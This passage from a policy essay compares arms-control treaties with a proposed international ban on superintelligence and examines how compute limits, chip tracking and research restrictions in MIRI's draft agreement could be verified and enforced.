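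Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a clause written for situations like Ukraine's keeps a country at war bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and it has since made and used new mines, some dropped by drones. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, argued that his country could not stay bound by conditions that did not restrain its enemy.

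The treaty still has 162 members, including Norway, which also borders Russia, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. But according to Último Segundo, Simone Wisotzki of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt told DW that the withdrawals set a dangerous precedent for other members under similar pressure.

The withdrawals suggest that a ban the great powers have not joined is least likely to hold among the countries that most fear one of them. Middle powers that banned superintelligence among themselves could face the same problem. A member might comply while it had no prospect of building it, then leave once it had the means and a hostile neighbour was ahead.

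### Biological and chemical weapons

The great powers did join the bans on biological and chemical weapons. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons and expected to gain little from biological ones. The Soviet Union helped write the 1972 convention, then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992.

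The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Biological weapons research is easy to disguise, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. A ban on dangerous AI research that relied on each government's word would have the same weakness.

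The chemical weapons treaty does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. By July 2023 they had confirmed that members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare all its stocks. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine again. In 2017 Syria's ally Russia vetoed an extension of the UN's investigation.

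Scharre and Lamberth say Syria used chemical weapons because Bashar al-Assad did not fear retribution. That is a little too strong, since the United States struck Syrian military sites in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. But the people Assad gassed had no chemical weapons to respond with. Germany also used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a country that could retaliate in kind.

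### Why some bans hold

Scharre and Lamberth explain the whole record of arms control, from ancient bans on poison to New START, by two conditions. States must want a limit, and the limit must be workable. How much they want it depends on how horrible the weapon seems and, usually more, on its military value. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but governments keep them because no other weapon does what they do. Gas has some military value, because even the threat of it makes enemy soldiers fight in masks that restrict their sight and breathing, but most governments decided that it was not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

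Whether a limit works depends on four conditions:

- The rule is clear enough for everyone to know what it forbids.
- Armies can obey it under the pressure of war.
- Each state can see whether the others are complying, through inspectors or its own intelligence.
- Only a few states have to agree.

"No gas" is a clear rule. Early in the twentieth century, governments instead tried to regulate the use of submarines and bombers, allowing some targets and forbidding others. These distinctions soon broke down in wartime.

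The landmine and cluster-munition treaties look like exceptions, because their definitions contain a lot of fine print. The cluster-munition treaty allows some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and attack a single target and destroys itself when it fails. The drafters put these compromises in the definitions so that the treaties could still be presented as total bans, which carry more stigma. Such definitions are harder to write for a technology that is still developing. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany began by releasing gas from canisters, which the wording did not cover.

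For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules based on a weapon's intended effect, such as permanent blindness, rather than on technical details that may change. This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI, because a limit on training compute is such a detail and inspectors cannot measure intent. A treaty could state its purpose in the text and let a technical body revise the compute limit.

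They also conclude that a limit's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. Countries broke binding treaties when they used gas in the First World War and bombed undefended cities in the Second. Yet members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement set up in 1985, have restricted exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from some weapons, such as neutron bombs, without any formal agreement. If legal status does matter so little, campaigners may be putting too much emphasis on a binding text and too little on what would make each side afraid to cheat.

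The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because people often learn how useful a weapon is only after armies have kept it or given it up. Scharre and Lamberth also wrote about military uses of AI, which they think states could limit one at a time. They compare a pledge of "no AI" to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialisation". Superintelligence is a narrower target than AI in general, and only a few countries could build it soon, which would make a limit more workable. The main difficulty is its expected military value, since by their reasoning a limit would require governments to fear the technology more than they wanted it.

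### Why the landmine campaign is hard to copy

Some political scientists think Stop Killer Robots has followed the earlier campaigns too closely. A mine is an object with a recognisable victim, and everybody can imagine being blinded, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, so it has no typical appearance and causes no typical injury. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the subject sound like science fiction and lets governments say it can wait.

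The legal argument against landmines does not transfer well to autonomous weapons either. Opponents of landmines said that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, which will always be true of a simple mine. Software may learn to make the distinction, perhaps better than a frightened soldier does. A campaign that depends on machines being indiscriminate could therefore lose its main argument if the software improves. These critics would put more weight on human dignity, because they think a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it makes no mistakes. They would also replace the demand for a ban with a duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require a list of forbidden machines.

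The critics also advised against leaving the CCW. Canada and Norway had led the earlier breakaways, but in 2020 only 30 countries supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and no influential government was leading the effort. The critics suggested instead challenging the CCW's custom of deciding by consensus and pushing for majority votes.

Events since then have supported part of this advice. The talks turned towards human control, and far more countries now want binding rules. But no one has overcome the consensus rule, and after three review conferences without a treaty, the case for leaving is stronger than it was in 2020.

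The critics' argument about framing applies even more to superintelligence, which has no victims. Campaigners against superintelligence are trying to prevent harm, so they can't document harm that has already happened, as the landmine campaign did. The laser campaign is a better model in that respect, because it relied on expert evidence about what the weapon would do.

### Whether treaties change behaviour or only attract the willing

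It is hard to tell from case histories what governments would have done without a treaty. Most members of the landmine treaty do not lay mines, but some would not have laid them even without the treaty. Researchers call this the selection problem, because states often choose to join treaties they already intend to obey.

A treaty can seem to work extremely well without changing what any country does. Suppose that ninety out of a hundred countries have no interest in nuclear weapons and join a treaty against them. The other ten stay out, and five of them build a bomb. Half the outsiders then have a bomb and none of the members does, but the members would not have built one without the treaty either.

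Researchers disagree about how much of the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is explained by selection, the tendency of countries that don't want the bomb to be the ones that join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted the bomb. Others wanted it but joined under pressure and then found it too risky to pursue. In the third kind, a new government wanted the bomb after its predecessor had joined, but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two kinds, and a country that wants a bomb has every reason to pretend it doesn't. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

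In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that countries choose whether to join a treaty. They estimated how likely each country was, in each year, to have ratified the NPT given its circumstances, then compared the behavior of members with that of non-members that had been about as likely to join. Among countries at high risk of seeking nuclear weapons, the estimated chance of starting to pursue them in a given year was 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it.

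If those rates stayed constant for a decade, about half of the high-risk non-members would try to get a bomb, compared with 11% of the members. That is a very large effect for a treaty, but matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and a leader's secret wish for a bomb is not in the data. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for this problem, and CSIS reports that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. There are also few cases, so reclassifying one or two secret programmes could change the result.

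Political scientists have had a similar argument about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Jana von Stein argued that this commitment mostly attracts countries already prepared to keep it. *Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to her, accepts that this selection is a real problem but maintains that a treaty can also constrain its members. The landmine withdrawals fit this view. The treaty constrained Poland and Finland, which gave up mines they might otherwise have kept, but only until they felt threatened.

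The NPT estimate is little help in judging whether a treaty could restrain the United States and China, because it covers countries that lack nuclear weapons and that stronger countries could pressure.

### A synthesis of 224 studies

The broadest statistical evidence is less favourable to treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) combined research on many kinds of treaties in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to be analysed together.

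These studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the researchers made the results comparable by converting each one into a z-statistic, which expresses how far an estimate is from zero relative to its uncertainty. This method can show whether treaties tend to move outcomes in the intended direction, but not how large the change is in lives or dollars.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Some treaties were followed by worse outcomes. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic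 rewards and expect no penalty for ignoring them.

Poirier and Hoffman examined four features that negotiators can put into treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* explains that enforcement covers specific penalties that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort.

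That conclusion is too sweeping for arms control. The synthesis acknowledges that some treaties have not been studied well enough to detect a benefit. An average for all security treaties can also hide one that works, and the NPT may be one. The synthesis also left out agreements between only two countries, including START and the other treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are the nearest models for a deal between the United States and China.

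Selection also remains a problem, because governments choose which treaties to join. Hoffman and colleagues combined existing studies and did not match members with non-members themselves, so their results are only as good as those studies. In their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, they proposed comparing results by study design, since weaker methods might give different answers. That comparison can reveal the problem without removing it. Governments also choose a treaty's terms, and they may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to obey. The same penalties might achieve much less in a treaty that its members meant to break.

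The finding on oversight does not necessarily count against AI inspections, because inspections and penalties depend on each other. A violation must be detected before anyone can punish it, and North Korea showed that detection achieves little without an agreed response.

Researchers found larger treaty effects when they measured around the time of signing, smaller ones after ratification, and none after entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, by drawing attention to a problem and bringing officials together. If so, talks on AI could do some good even before any country ratified a treaty. But governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change course, which would produce the same pattern.

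Treaties negotiated in small groups also did better than those with hundreds of participants. Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that fewer than about five countries seemed to work best. Negotiators at large conferences tend to weaken a text until everyone can accept it, though small groups may also succeed because their members already agree. This favours starting a frontier AI treaty with the few governments that could build the most dangerous systems and inviting the rest to join later.

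## Technical studies of whether a ban could be checked and enforced

The most detailed draft of a ban on superintelligence is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. It proposes a coalition that would begin with the United States and China as its leaders. Other countries would join to keep access to AI chips or to avoid sanctions. Later studies have examined which parts of such a plan inspectors could carry out.

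### What the MIRI draft would require

The draft treats any developer who breaks its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. The main limits apply to training compute, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over all code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
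| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Developers have already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The largest training runs use about five times more compute each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody can tell from the size of a run what the model will be able to do, and they think setting the limit too high would be far more dangerous than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models.

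A separate limit on chips would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network to house them in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, though those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

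The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and sends inspectors. The council could also amend the agreement without the consent of the other members. This would let it respond quickly to new technology, but many governments would hesitate to join on those terms.

The council's voting rule also weakens inspections. A member could ask for a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, but both council members, China and the United States, would have to approve it. Each could therefore block visits to sites in its own country. As a partial remedy, under the draft each would run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learns.

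If sanctions and similar pressure failed, any member could, as a last resort, sabotage a forbidden project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first hand over or disable its large chip clusters. North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that this is a sensible precaution.

### How long a banned training run would take

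The chip limit is meant to make the training limit hard to break in secret. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format the draft uses as its standard. Real training runs waste part of this capacity, so assume that the chips achieve half of it. Sixteen of them then perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second.

At that speed, 10^22 operations take about 14 days, and the banned level, 10^24, takes about four years. MIRI's figures are 7.3 days and two years because its researchers assume that developers would use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. On either estimate, a group that stayed below the chip limit could soon reach the level that requires monitoring, but would need years to reach the banned one.

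The time needed falls in proportion to the number of chips. About 63 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a year, and 1,000 could do it in 23 days.

### How better methods erode a fixed limit

These times are calculated as if a model of a given ability will always need the same amount of compute, but the amount falls as researchers find better algorithms and training data. If it falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a developer needs only 1/g^t of the original compute. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable models every year.

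Estimates of g vary widely. MIRI's draft uses 3. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts it at about 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates. The table applies each estimate to a model that 16 H100s would now take four years to train.

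| Yearly fall in compute needed | Training time on 16 H100s after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 5 months | 14 days |
| 60 times | 24 days | 10 hours |

By Epoch AI's central estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would fit under the 10^24 limit in two years. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which MIRI's researchers consider undesirable even if it were possible.

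Algorithmic progress may erode a ban on larger training runs more slowly than its past pace suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If developers could no longer enlarge their training runs, they would gain less from discoveries of this kind.

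That result comes from small experiments, though, and Epoch AI points out that it involves extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Much of the recent progress may also come from better training data, some of it generated by larger models. A cap on new training would not stop this, because developers could still use existing large models to help train small ones.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a rate of about 3 from the falling price of running openly available models. This supports the lower estimates only indirectly, because it measures the cost of using models rather than training them. But even a factor of 3 would undermine a fixed limit within a few years, which is why the MIRI draft also restricts research.

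### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest part of the system to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the processors' finest circuits. Nobody could build a comparable factory in secret today. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argued in the online magazine Persuasion that governments could monitor a ban because the supply chain is so narrow. MIRI's researchers agree but note that China is developing its own supply chain.

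Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest probably have traceable owners too, but perhaps a million may not. Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is. Epoch AI's public list of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, although Epoch AI was not trying to find every site. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

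Miotti says satellites can easily track the data centres that train powerful AI, and this is true of the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw 10 megawatts and need unusually large cooling equipment. They rely on a single study, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one, though intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

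The next table combines their findings with the arithmetic above. It includes a limit of 10^27, a thousand times MIRI's limit, because Miotti and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute have each proposed it.

| Hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^27 | How visible it is if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6 months | 630 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |
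| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 6 years | Mostly detectable by satellite |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 7.6 months | Very hard to hide |

MIRI's limit is much harder to police than Miotti's or Aguirre's. A site too small for satellites to identify could break it within a month. Breaking a limit of 10^27 operations within a year would take about 63,000 H100s, which would be difficult to hide. But the higher limit would also permit far more capable models, and nobody knows whether those would be safe. Better training methods would eventually make such models possible under the lower limit too. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate of improvement, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need only 10^24 in three years.

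Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Many metal smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors would have to visit a site to find out what it was doing. A site with 1,000 chips uses about one megawatt and would attract even less attention. If a government hid its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 of them.

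The MIRI draft relies on sales records, interviews with technicians, and informants to find smaller clusters. It would put the largest sites under monitoring on the first day, those above 100 chips by day 100, and the rest within two years. The later stages are the least certain, and the delay would give governments time to hide chips.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors in a declared data centre would have to distinguish banned training from inference (running a finished model). If they couldn't, under the MIRI draft the operator would switch the chips off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. That check needs no new technology, but nobody could use the services the chips provide while they were off.

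Engineers have begun to test a less costly method, measuring the electricity a chip uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in which a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software learned what the chip's permitted work looked like and flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

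This result is impressive, but its scale is very small. The model had only 168 million parameters, whereas large models have hundreds of billions, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector. The method also depends on honest recordings of permitted work, and could miss hidden training if an operator corrupted them. At the same rate of false alarms, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors might ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, but the experiment used a single chip and so cannot show whether that would work.

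Kimpson also describes two earlier tests from 2026, in which software learned from labelled examples to recognise training, with 97% accuracy in one test and 98% in the other. When training was disguised in some ways that the examples didn't include, detection fell below 50%, although an additional check in one of the studies restored it to at least 98%.

Methods for whole data centres are less advanced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's external traffic where it enters and leaves the building, instead of monitoring each chip. Inspectors could then compare the record with the operator's account of what the chips had done.

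Other proposals would build the checks into the chips, by making a chip's location verifiable or preventing it from running without a licence. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that engineers need two to five years to make such mechanisms secure against a competent government that fears being caught. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, says in *The Closing Window* (2026) that monitoring tools still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

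### Verifying limits on research

Research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre. The MIRI draft would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft, lists 28 possible methods governments could use to check compliance.

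The main difficulty is that much of this research needs little equipment. Around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, according to an earlier study by Barnett. The draft would let anyone own more than twice that much hardware without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need larger clusters to find out which will work, and those are easier for inspectors to detect. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so inspectors might also notice if they disappeared into a secret project.

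Some of Scher's methods are ready to use, because governments already know how to interview scientists, gather intelligence and protect informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, and a treaty body could offer similar rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. Other methods need much more development. For example, AI could review a company's code and report only suspected violations, but inspectors would need to know that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. No one can yet reliably prove which data a developer used to train a model.

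One of the most promising methods is for inspectors to check the code before a large training run on monitored chips, looking for techniques that nobody had used before the ban. Even if inspectors never found the researchers who made a forbidden discovery on a few hidden chips, those researchers could not apply it on the world's largest computers. They could still use it in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

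Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, and calls this figure speculative. If so, the limits would still erode, but more slowly. Automation would also make informants and interviews much less useful, because a secret project now needs both experts and chips but will need only chips once AI can do the research itself. Scher expects much of this shift within several years.

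### What delay would cost

Barnett distinguishes losses that governments could reverse from those they probably could not. A country that refuses inspections can change its mind, and voters can reduce the influence of AI companies. But smuggled chips are difficult to recover, and it is almost impossible to make people forget a better algorithm or to prove that nobody has kept a copy of a dangerous model.

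The last of these matters most. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor the use of even small clusters, and Barnett thinks containing the model might be prohibitively difficult.

The 2025 draft allows people to keep using existing models because, in August of that year, its authors did not think those models could do much to advance superintelligence. Since then, AI has taken over a growing share of research at the leading companies. An agreement signed now might therefore have to restrict the use of existing models, which the draft was designed to avoid.

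Barnett finds no clear point of no return and advises governments to act early. They could track chips, keep chip-making in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring and require companies to report what their models can do. None of this would halt AI development, so it might suit governments that are unsure whether they will ever want a ban. Without a clear point of no return, however, Barnett cannot show how much time is left, or that the opportunity still exists.

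The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treats early adoption as unlikely. When it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, its abstract still said that the political will did not exist. The paper suggests that the United States and China begin with joint declarations, secure communication between officials and confidential exchanges about their most important AI systems. They would then give advance notice of large training runs, and only after that accept binding limits. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles one of the early steps but does not commit either government to the later ones.

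### Objections to enforcement

Verifying the research limits would require intrusive surveillance. Governments might question scientists about their work, track where they work and install monitoring software on their computers. MIRI's researchers reply that the restrictions would be narrow, and that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and keeps nuclear weapons research secret. These examples show that such controls are possible, but AI research is much more open than weapons research, and many more people would come under suspicion. Scher concedes that governments could misuse some of the methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated reviews that reveal only violations would reduce this danger, if engineers can make them reliable.

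A related fear is that the system would strengthen authoritarian governments, because it would concentrate AI chips in known places and give officials power over who may use them. The draft argues that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That argument will persuade readers who expect a controllable superintelligence fairly soon, but readers who think it is decades away, or will never come, would have to accept new state powers now to prevent a tyranny they don't expect.

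The benefits lost under a ban are hard to measure. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI capabilities, hurt the industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead. To limit the damage, the plan would let people use existing models and develop AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery. But the researchers also expect that the halt might have to last for decades, and some advances in medicine or science may depend on more capable general models. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction reason enough to accept these losses, though someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably refuse to accept them.

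The draft's most dangerous provision permits the use of force. A country that attacked a data centre would have to explain why, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The draft's rationale is that stating these rules openly would deter violations and make abuse less likely. It bases the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

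Mistakes would also be likely, because small sites are the hardest to identify. A country might bomb a laboratory that had not violated the ban, or use a false accusation as a pretext for an attack. The council would review each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself.

The draft's precedents include the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would risk nuclear war, so the threat of one would be credible mainly against weaker countries. Barnett expects that leaders who feared superintelligence enough to restrain their own companies would be willing to enforce the rules on others. But for the United States and China, which matter most, the agreement would depend on that fear and on each country's ability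 to resume development if the other cheated.
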